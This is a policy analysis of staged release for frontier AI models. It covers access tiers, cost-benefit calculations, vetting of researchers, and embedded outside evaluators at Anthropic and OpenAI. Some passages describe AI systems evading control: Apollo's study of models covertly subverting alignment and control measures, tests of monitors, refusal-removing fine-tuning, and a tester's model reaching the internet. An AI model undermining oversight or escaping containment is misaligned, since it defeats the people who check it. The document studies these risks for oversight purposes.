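Defences matter because the same model does less harm in a society prepared for it. Tse and colleagues include this in their thresholds, so a model could be too risky to publish one year and acceptable later. But there is no agreed way to measure readiness, and a developer that wants to publish can pick encouraging signs. Activity can also be mistaken for readiness. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws found with AI, and said it had begun receiving and prioritising reports, but gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Commey proposes more concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of the open-source software that others depend on.

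Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that selected defenders have their protection in place before sophisticated attackers get a comparable model and before the public release:

chance = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers take three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working. Extending it forever would barely raise that chance, because attackers would still usually obtain a substitute before defenders deployed protection. If defenders also took three months, the chance would rise to 50%.

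Elapsed time is therefore a poor criterion on its own, especially where substitutes arrive quickly. According to UK AISI's July 2026 figures, cited by Commey, leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity, compared with a previous gap of six to ten months. A minimum period is still useful because some problems take time to appear, and a maximum period forces the developer to review the evidence again.

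A clean record isn't enough to justify moving up, because it doesn't carry over to a tier with new powers, though a bad record is a good reason not to move up. Similarly, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the lack of catastrophic misuse of open models so far is not evidence that they are safe, because the models keep getting more capable.

### Three frameworks compared

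Since each criterion fails in some cases, several groups have tried to combine them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning, and its systems have open weights. The second is for research and development, with controls that tighten as capability rises. The third is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use and which may not be downloaded.

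They rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field where people will use it, and a combined measure of its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, stakes, purpose and safety)

A model's highest rating sets its tier, so a coding agent rated 2 for capability and 3 for autonomy goes into the third tier, even if its developer offers it for education. This rule is simple and hard to game, because a low rating on one measure can't offset a high one on another. But it doesn't account for comparable public models or outside defences, so it could keep a model closed when doing so no longer protects anyone.

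Tse and colleagues instead ask for an overall judgement of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how resilient society is. This judgement places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The approach considers more of the relevant facts, but two reviewers could weigh them differently and reach opposite conclusions. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, want openness in proportion to demonstrated safety, but leave AI safety institutes and subject specialists to set the thresholds.

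| | Toh and Jain | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides access | The worst of four ratings | An overall judgement of risk | Evidence that developers can manage the risks |
| Role of comparable public models | None in the ratings | Help determine how much testing and protection a release needs | Show the need for common standards |
| What happens when safety is unproven | The narrowest access in the tier, or the next tier up | Lower thresholds and wider margins for open weights | The weights stay closed or go only to vetted researchers |
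| When weights stay closed | Always, for frontier systems | While the model crosses a red line, and sometimes in the yellow zone | Until the evidence is good enough, which may be never |

In the first framework, Toh and Jain describe the third tier as systems "at or near the frontier". If regulators applied that literally, a model would drop a tier whenever a stronger one appeared, even though it was no less dangerous than before. Their preferred boundary, which relies mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, avoids this ratchet as long as regulators keep the pass marks fixed.

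None of the frameworks gives a number that a developer could apply immediately. In a first draft of the criteria, the highest-rating rule would work well for deciding which models need a full review, and the broader judgement of Tse and colleagues would work well for the review itself.

### Conditions developers have set

Developers have begun to state their own conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the aim as making sure that safety and security keep up with development.

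This hold restricts breadth and depends on the state of the safeguards, which makes it better than a fixed delay. But "improve" is a weak standard by itself, since filters that go from missing 5% of dangerous requests to missing 4.9% have improved. A firmer condition would name the attacks the filters must withstand, the highest failure rate the company would accept, and who would measure it.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This is a sensible use of a date, because the company will decide in January whether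 to restart training instead of restarting it automatically.

OpenAI also attaches conditions to steps before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, use by staff and release to customers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear engineering. A developer could write one for each access tier, so that critics could see which step of the argument had failed.

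Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then opened the model more widely through an API. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, report that the company published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. The order was sound, but a model can fail an evaluation that the company has completed, so an outsider would need the pass marks to judge whether the results could have stopped the release.

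### A worked decision

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Moving up a tier brings benefits worth 10, and if the model is dangerous, the harm costs 100. Staying at the current tier is worth 0. (All these numbers are invented.) Moving up at once is worth

10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.0

The developer could run a test first. The test catches 80% of dangerous models, wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and costs 1 in delay. Out of 1,000 such models, 950 are safe and 855 of those pass. The other 50 are dangerous and 10 of those pass. So the developer moves up 86.5% of the time, and 1% of the time it moves up with a dangerous model:

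0.865 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 6.65

Testing is better here. It gives up some benefit through delay and false alarms, but prevents much more harm.

Now suppose that comparable weights are already public, so that 70 of the 100 units of harm would happen anyway and the release is responsible for only 30. Moving up at once is then worth 8.5, and testing first is worth 7.35. Moving up is the better choice here because the test has less harm to prevent, even though it is just as accurate. The two choices are worth the same when the release is responsible for about 59 units.

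| Harm the release is responsible for | Moving up at once | Testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.75 | 7.60 |
| 30 | 8.50 | 7.35 |
| 59 | 7.05 | 7.06 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 6.65 |
| 1,000 | −40.00 | −2.35 |

The top row might describe a hosted tier, where the developer can cut off access to a dangerous model within weeks and so prevent most of the harm. That would justify a lighter test for hosted access than for releasing the weights, but not for a danger that could do all its damage on the first day.

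Marginal reasoning also has to cover benefits. If the public already has a comparable model, this release probably adds benefits of less than 10. With benefits of 3 and attributable harm of 30, moving up at once is worth 1.5 and testing first is worth about 1.3. Both values are small, so the developer would lose little by waiting for better evidence.

### Who gains from a release

The figure of 30 decided the example, and a developer has to get it from somewhere. Commey's welfare model offers a method. It separates defenders from two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will go looking for a substitute if a developer withholds a model. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get. For each group, the capability that a release adds, judged *t* years ahead, is

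added capability = *q* × e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group, and *λ* is the rate at which the group would otherwise obtain a substitute. The second part of the formula is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17. After a year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it now therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Opportunists would almost never have found a substitute, so they gain almost the whole capability.

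In the worked decision, suppose sophisticated attackers would cause 70 units of harm and opportunists 30. If the comparable public model is one like Kimi K3, which only well-equipped groups can run, the sophisticated attackers already have what they need, so the release is responsible only for the opportunists' 30. If no comparable model is public and the baseline rates apply, the release is responsible for 0.39 × 70 + 30, or about 57, judged a year ahead. This is so close to the break-even point that a small change in any of the estimates would reverse the decision. A developer in this position should find out more about who could use the model before arguing about the test.

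### The case for opening at once

The best argument for immediate release starts with the people whom restriction delays:

1. Sophisticated attackers will get comparable abilities through theft, distillation or another country's open models.
2. Many defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers and small hospitals, don't have those routes.
3. Withholding a model therefore gives the attackers a longer period of advantage.
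4. Open weights also support research and private uses that hosted access can't, and reduce everyone's dependence on a few companies.
5. The developer should therefore publish the weights now.

Commey proves that the third step holds in the mathematical model exactly when sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes faster than defenders do. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out irreversible losses and opportunists, who gain the most from an open release. At the baseline settings, the best policy was to give selected defenders the AI model first and publish it with safeguards later. Publishing with safeguards immediately was a close second. The best delay was 1.72 years, but this was near the mathematical model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

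Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. When Commey changed those ranges, the share for permanent control moved between 7.7% and 32.3%. The results show that no policy is best under all reasonable assumptions, so anyone who favours one policy for every AI model needs evidence that the inputs to Commey's analysis always fall in the range where that policy is best.

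Developers also have financial reasons to restrict a model or release it openly. Restricting access protects subscription income, while open release can undercut a rival and leave other people to suffer the harm from misuse.

### The case for never opening some models

Toh and Jain argue that frontier weights should stay closed. The developer's tests provide little evidence about the versions that other people make after publication, and nobody has to test those. A developer that hosts the model can still correct a mistake, which matters more the more harm the model could cause.

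The bottom row of the worked example supports this for the most dangerous models. A model that passes the test still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If the harm would be 1,000, the expected harm is about 12, which is more than the benefit of 10, so moving up loses value even after testing. A better test might change that, but without one the developer should keep the weights.

Toh and Jain accept two serious objections to their scheme: closed frontier models concentrate power in the companies that own them, and other developers may publish equally dangerous models anyway. They answer the first by proposing wide access to less capable models and structured access to the strongest, and claim only that their scheme would make dangerous releases rarer.

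Deciding never to release a model's weights is also a prediction about defences that don't exist yet. Thinking Machines notes that a model too risky to open today may become safer to open as the world changes. That seems likely for many cyber abilities, because a model that can find a flaw is less dangerous once people have patched it. It is much less clear for a model that could help a novice cause a pandemic, since societies can't immunise people in a few weeks. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too capable for any safe form of openness. Without settling that question, a developer can withhold the weights indefinitely and state which facts would reopen the decision, while accepting that some models may never meet those conditions.

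### When to hold and when to move back

Holding means keeping existing access but not widening it. Moving back means taking some access away. A developer needs less evidence for either than for moving up, because it can usually reverse a pause. Suppose a one-week pause does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 units if a warning were real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is real is above 5%, so the developer doesn't have to prove first that the model is dangerous. It should still consider the disruption to researchers, since frequent false alarms could ruin long experiments.

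Changes to the model are the most obvious triggers for reassessment. Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest the affected parts whenever they make a material change to the training data, the later training, the architecture, the tools or the form of release. Each time OpenAI decides to accept a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons might no longer hold.

Events elsewhere can matter as much. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised defences. UK AISI estimated that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer that assumed attackers could afford ten attempts might find they can afford several hundred.

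The release of new model weights by a foreign developer is an unusual trigger because it can support either moving up or moving back. It lowers the marginal risk of publishing a similar model, but it also brings the total risk closer to any fixed limit.

A published model cannot be moved back to a more restricted stage. If one turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures in the wider world, such as controls on the sites that host it.

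### A sample schedule

With its refusals removed, a hypothetical hosted model can carry out cyberattacks that no public model can, but it gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. The developer might publish the following schedule before giving outsiders access. The numbers are illustrative, and each entry test needs evidence that has not expired.

| Access | Entry test | Stop condition | What the developer can withdraw |
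|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, 50 vetted researchers | Testers have measured the helpful-only version, and monitoring staff catch at least 19 of 20 planted misuse attempts | A confirmed serious misuse, or a general way past the safeguards that staff can't fix in two days | All accounts, but not answers already given |
| Hosted access to internals, 10 specialists | An outside team with the same hooks fails to extract weights in four weeks | A download above the agreed limit, or signs of weight extraction | The connection, but not what the specialists have learned |
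| Queries, anyone | 3,000 independently written harmful requests produce no dangerous answer, and defenders have installed fixes for 90% of the serious flaws that researchers found | Monitoring finds dangerous answers to more than one harmful request in 1,000, or a general way past the safeguards appears | The service for everyone, or only its cyber abilities |
| Hosted fine-tuning, 100 vetted researchers | Outside teams who can fine-tune the model get past deliberately weakened filters, but not the real ones | A tuned model gives dangerous help despite the filters, or a dataset that removes refusals leaks | Tuned models and future training, but not data or methods |
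| Weights, anyone | After independent fine-tuning with search and agent tools, the model adds little to current public models, total growth since 2026 is within the limit, and defenders have met their milestones | Before publication, any failed or expired test | Nothing that anyone has copied |

The access described in the first two rows could open in the same week, because the jump in cyber capability is itself a reason to give specialists early access. Public queries and vetted fine-tuning can open in either order, because neither entry test depends on the other.

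The weights fail their entry test at the start because no public model has the same cyber abilities, which makes the marginal risk of releasing them high. The developer withholds them and reviews that decision every three months.

Suppose in the fifth month someone releases a new tool for running agents, and it doubles the model's success rate in simulated attacks. The capability tests for the helpful-only version and the test of the public safeguards are now out of date. The developer switches off cyber abilities for the public until it retests the filters with the new tool. It keeps the vetted researchers' access open under closer monitoring, because it needs their help with the retest.

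In the ninth month, another company publishes the weights of a similarly capable model that needs 64 accelerators to run. The developer reruns its calculation. Well-funded attackers now have a substitute, but opportunists don't, and the developer's own model runs on a single machine. The marginal risk has fallen but isn't yet low, so the weights stay closed for now. If defenders meet their milestones and an independent team finds that the model adds little even for opportunists, the developer can publish it, as long as total growth since 2026 is still within the limit. If growth has passed the limit, the developer has to review the limit in public before publishing anything.

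## Choosing the researchers, securing their access and controlling the decision

The sample schedule doesn't specify who chooses the 50 vetted researchers and the ten specialists, or who rules on each entry test. A developer that does both jobs could leave out the researchers most likely to embarrass it and then accept its own evidence.

### What vetting can establish

A developer can test a model by sending it 3,000 harmful requests and counting the failures, but it has no similar test for a researcher. It has to judge them from a few facts about their past, such as what they have published, who will vouch for them and how they have handled sensitive material. These facts can go out of date even while the model stays the same, because a researcher can change jobs, run into debt or lose a password.

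How much each kind of evidence matters depends on who has access and to what. Nobody can vet the millions of people who use a public chatbot, so its safety depends on the model and its safeguards. When ten specialists query a helpful-only model with the filters off, safety depends mainly on the specialists and the systems they work on.

| Check | Possible evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
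| Identity | Official documents, a video call, a physical login key | Someone takes over a genuine researcher's account |
| Purpose | A short plan stating the question and the access it needs | The researcher has a second purpose |
| Institution | Confirmation from someone who can discipline the researcher | The institution doesn't supervise the work |
| Security | An inspection of devices, storage and test environments | A fault appears after the inspection |
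| Conflicts of interest | Declared shares, payments, job offers and close relationships | The researcher leaves something out |

Purpose is the hardest of these to verify, but a written plan helps. For example, a study of how fine-tuning removes refusals doesn't need activations, so if a researcher with that project starts downloading them, staff have a reason to ask why.

An institution's name is weaker evidence than it looks, because a university email address proves only that someone can use that email account. Distillers, for example, have abused Anthropic's educational accounts.

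Even with good vetting, most rejected applicants will be honest, because dishonest applicants are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people apply and ten of them intend misuse. If the process rejects 80% of those ten and 10% of the others, it rejects eight dangerous applicants and 99 honest ones, and admits two dangerous applicants and 891 honest ones. The developer therefore still has to monitor the people it admits, and it shouldn't treat a rejection as proof of bad intent.

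### When the tester's systems fail

Vetting individuals does little about weaknesses in the organisations they work for. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key it used to access public models, and later someone systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. At Irregular, the outside tester, a misconfigured environment let OpenAI's models reach the public internet.

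Cyber evaluations need particular care because testers ask the model to break into computer systems. A mistake in setting up the tester's network can turn a simulated attack into a real one. Before supplying a strong model, the developer could plant a way out of the test environment and check whether the tester's staff notice a weaker model using it. The developer should also keep its own way to shut the model off, since the tester's staff may be asleep when something goes wrong.

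Testers have to be able to report faults in their own systems without automatically losing their access. Otherwise, they have a reason to keep quiet about them.

### Matching the checks to the access

Ranking researchers on a single scale of trust would miss differences between the risks. The table gives a rough judgement of what a dishonest or careless researcher could do with each kind of access, assuming the developer keeps its usual filters and monitoring except where noted.

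| Access | Direct misuse of the model | Leak of harmful methods or data | Theft of weights or design secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, safeguards on | Low | Low | Low |
| Queries, helpful-only model, filters off | High | Medium | Low |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Medium | High | Low |
| Hosted access to internals | Low | Medium | High without limits on downloads |
| Embedded work in the developer's offices | Depends on the models opened | High | High |
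| A copy of the weights | High | High | The researcher already has them |

Each column calls for different precautions. For direct misuse, identity checks and a clear purpose matter most, along with monitoring where testers can accept it. To prevent leaks, the developer has to check how researchers store their results, because even a biologist it trusts completely with dangerous questions may keep files on an insecure laptop. Conflicts of interest matter more for theft of design secrets, because an evaluator might later work for a competitor.

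### Embedded assessments at Anthropic

Embedded assessment currently gives outsiders the deepest access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this immediately.

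On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it has no veto over them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

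METR's first report under this arrangement showed how much that power matters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

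This is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research might speed up everyone's research. Still, readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. To address this, a second evaluator could review the full evidence and state publicly whether it agrees with METR. This would test METR's judgement without publishing the secrets, though a few more people would see them.

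METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. Without the right to disclose redactions, readers couldn't tell a heavily edited report from a complete one.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September, following Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the resulting programme on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table compares the assessors' four projects with METR's work at Anthropic.

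| Assessor and company | What the assessor examines | What the company opens |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it builds them | Internal tools, at about the level of its own risk assessment teams |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
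| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

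Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to study subversion, by which it means a model undermining the measures that align or control it or its successors. It wanted to find out whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot beginning in early December 2026. OpenAI agreed to give Transluce access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can bring some of its own tools and tests and can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

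Goodfire's project is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work should count mainly as help with safety research, even though the company also plans to publish what it learns.

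METR's first project at OpenAI covers only one training run, but METR sets its own priorities and can design new experiments as it learns more. It can also look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second project, which would assess the monitoring.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics objected at once that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

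Apollo's assessors can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An engineer who knows that a monitor often fails can save an assessor weeks of searching, but might not volunteer this if the company will hear about the conversation first.

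OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

Ahmad may well be right, but that doesn't answer the criticism. A company can let outsiders use its most sensitive tools for one narrow question and still give them much less freedom than its own staff have. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz's reading seems the fairest. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but agrees with the critics that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

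The dispute grew sharper in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Apollo had said earlier that the pilot didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation.

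The published terms are vague enough to allow this disagreement, since OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage of the work. But Apollo's announced questions also include internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Apollo couldn't answer those with access to part of one model's training, so if Meinke's description is accurate, the scope no longer matches the stated purpose.

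Finding no problems is also weaker evidence when the assessor's scope is narrow. In a hypothetical training run with 20 equal parts, two of which show signs of subversion, an assessor who sees one part chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing both. If the company chooses the part, nobody can calculate that chance. The assessor should be able to choose which parts to see, or at least to draw the sample at random from a complete list.

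Both sides could have avoided much of this by attaching a list of models, dates and types of record to the contract before work started, and by naming someone outside OpenAI's management to settle disputes about the list. Transluce's terms provide part of this by letting it take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

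### Rights to publish

Publication rights determine whether the public learns what an assessment found. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required written approval to publish. They also treated the agreement's terms as confidential, which would stop an assessor from explaining the conditions it had worked under. One excerpt ended most confidentiality obligations after two years, with an exception for trade secrets.

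The 2026 agreements are better. Apollo Research will publish two reports, including its methods and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

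Two restrictions remain serious. The first is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could publish this if it could confirm the gap from the system's records. Without such records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a statement, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could only report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

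This rule reasonably protects the company from rumours, but asking for confirmation may reveal who talked. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings exposed the danger of self-policing. Whatever the reasons for those firings, an employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to speak candidly, so contracts should forbid retaliation against staff who answer assessors' questions.

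The second restriction prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models matter because OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to one of them. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone besides OpenAI's managers will know about any problem, but the public won't be told at least until OpenAI releases the model.

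Companies also want time to fix problems before outsiders describe them publicly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had included such a delay in seven principles for outside assessors. A short delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's monitoring is inadequate, unless the details would show people how to evade the monitoring. In either case, the contract needs to set a date when the delay ends, because otherwise the company could block publication indefinitely.

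### What governments have asked for

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks. A company may skip this before release if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

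The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't prescribe one level for every model. Evaluation teams should get the access that the risk and the method require, which may include activations, gradients, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company also has to consider the security risks of giving this access. Charnock and colleagues devised their levels AL1 to AL3 because the code doesn't specify when each kind of access is appropriate.

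This flexibility suits a field in which the useful tests keep changing, but it also lets a company call shallow access appropriate and leaves the regulator to prove otherwise. An evaluator could help the regulator by listing, before the work begins, the conclusions it won't be able to draw without deeper access. If the company still refuses that access, the regulator can weigh the refusal against the risk.

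In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic summarises the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since a company could keep it by working with an evaluator for a week and showing them a finished product. OpenAI presented its November programme as living up to the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he thinks the programme breaks Altman's separate promise.

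### Whether embedded evaluators can be a check

Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. In Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the answer is no. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A check on a company has to be independent of it, have enough staff, and hold authority that the company can't withdraw.
2. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.
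3. METR has few people for the size of the job.
4. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.
5. METR therefore can't check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank.

The fourth step alone is enough for the conclusion. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The second step is also fair, because an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw. The third may become less true, because METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. That could pay for many more evaluators, though hiring enough qualified people takes time.

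But an evaluator can be useful without controlling a company. METR told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, a fact Anthropic might not have volunteered. Gyges is right that nobody should treat METR's presence as a regulator's approval. It is better to treat METR as a source of evidence and ask who has the power to act on what it finds.

### Who should decide that a criterion is met

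Four kinds of decision-maker could rule that a model has met the criterion for the next tier.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and can act within hours | Gains from releasing it and from keeping critics away |
| An independent panel | Has no product to sell | Depends on the developer for information |
| An auditor | Can check evidence against a stated standard | May depend on the developer for future work |
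| A government | Can demand records and stop a release by law | May lack expertise or act for political reasons |

Recent events give reasons to worry about developers, auditors and governments. OpenAI decided how to interpret the scope of an assessment of its own models. METR, the closest thing to an auditor in these cases, couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Cybersecurity experts criticised the US government directive that led to the Fable 5 shutdown.

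Asking whether a criterion is met often mixes a factual question with a judgement about acceptable risk. If the schedule says that monitoring staff must catch 19 of 20 planted misuse attempts, an auditor can plant them and count how many are caught. Counting can't settle whether 19 out of 20 is good enough, and neither the developer nor its auditor has any special right to decide that for the people who would bear the harm. A panel or a government should approve the required catch rate before testing starts.

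The factual part could follow Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer states a specific safety claim and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it. Each entry test in a staged release could become one of these claims. Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. So that the findings do affect the decision, a contract could require the tier to stay closed if the evaluators refute the claim or can't get the access they need to test it.

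A developer's incentives also vary by decision. It has a reason to open a model to the public too early, because this earns money, and to delay letting a hostile researcher read the model's activations, because this earns little and may lose it a good deal. One rule can't correct both errors. For example, if every decision requires the agreement of both the developer and a panel, the panel can stop a premature release, but the developer can still keep every critic out.

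The developer and an independent panel should therefore both have to agree before access becomes broad or the weights leave the company's servers. For a small number of researchers in the hosted tiers, the panel should be able to approve an applicant over the developer's objection, unless the developer identifies a specific security problem. Bucknall and Trager's proposal for a board independent of the company's research comes close to this. Anyone responsible for safety should be able to pause access immediately.

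The panel needs its own information, because a panel that sees only the developer's summaries will mostly approve what the developer wants. The Transluce pilot avoids this problem by sending the full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. However, that committee belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it is less independent than a panel whose members OpenAI and its foundation can't appoint or remove.

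Governments have the best claim to the final decision when a mistake, such as releasing weights that would help a novice start a pandemic, could cause an irreversible catastrophe. For routine decisions, such as whether one more laboratory can use hooks, a government office would probably add delay but little knowledge. It could do more good by funding evaluators and protecting their access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could do this.

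### Researchers whom nobody invites

A small group of evaluators does most of this work, and METR is embedded at both companies. Few organisations have the skills, but relying on so few means that one group's blind spots could affect several companies' safety claims. At a conference in October 2026, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, Solaiman, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess and that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare. She also pointed out that reproducing a test may require the weights, as EconoTimes reported. Outsiders who weren't invited may therefore be unable to check the evaluators' work.

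Some researchers can't afford to take part. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment from it. That protects Transluce's independence, but a small group without donors couldn't send staff to San Francisco for six weeks on the same terms. If all the large developers paid into a shared fund run by someone else, smaller groups could take part without relying on the company they assess for income.

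Companies can also exclude critics without saying so. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper reasons, but a company could treat a researcher's past public criticism of it as a conflict of interest, so the terms should say that it isn't one. The developer could also fill some places by lottery from everyone who passes the security checks, which would prevent it from choosing those people for the conclusions they are likely to reach.

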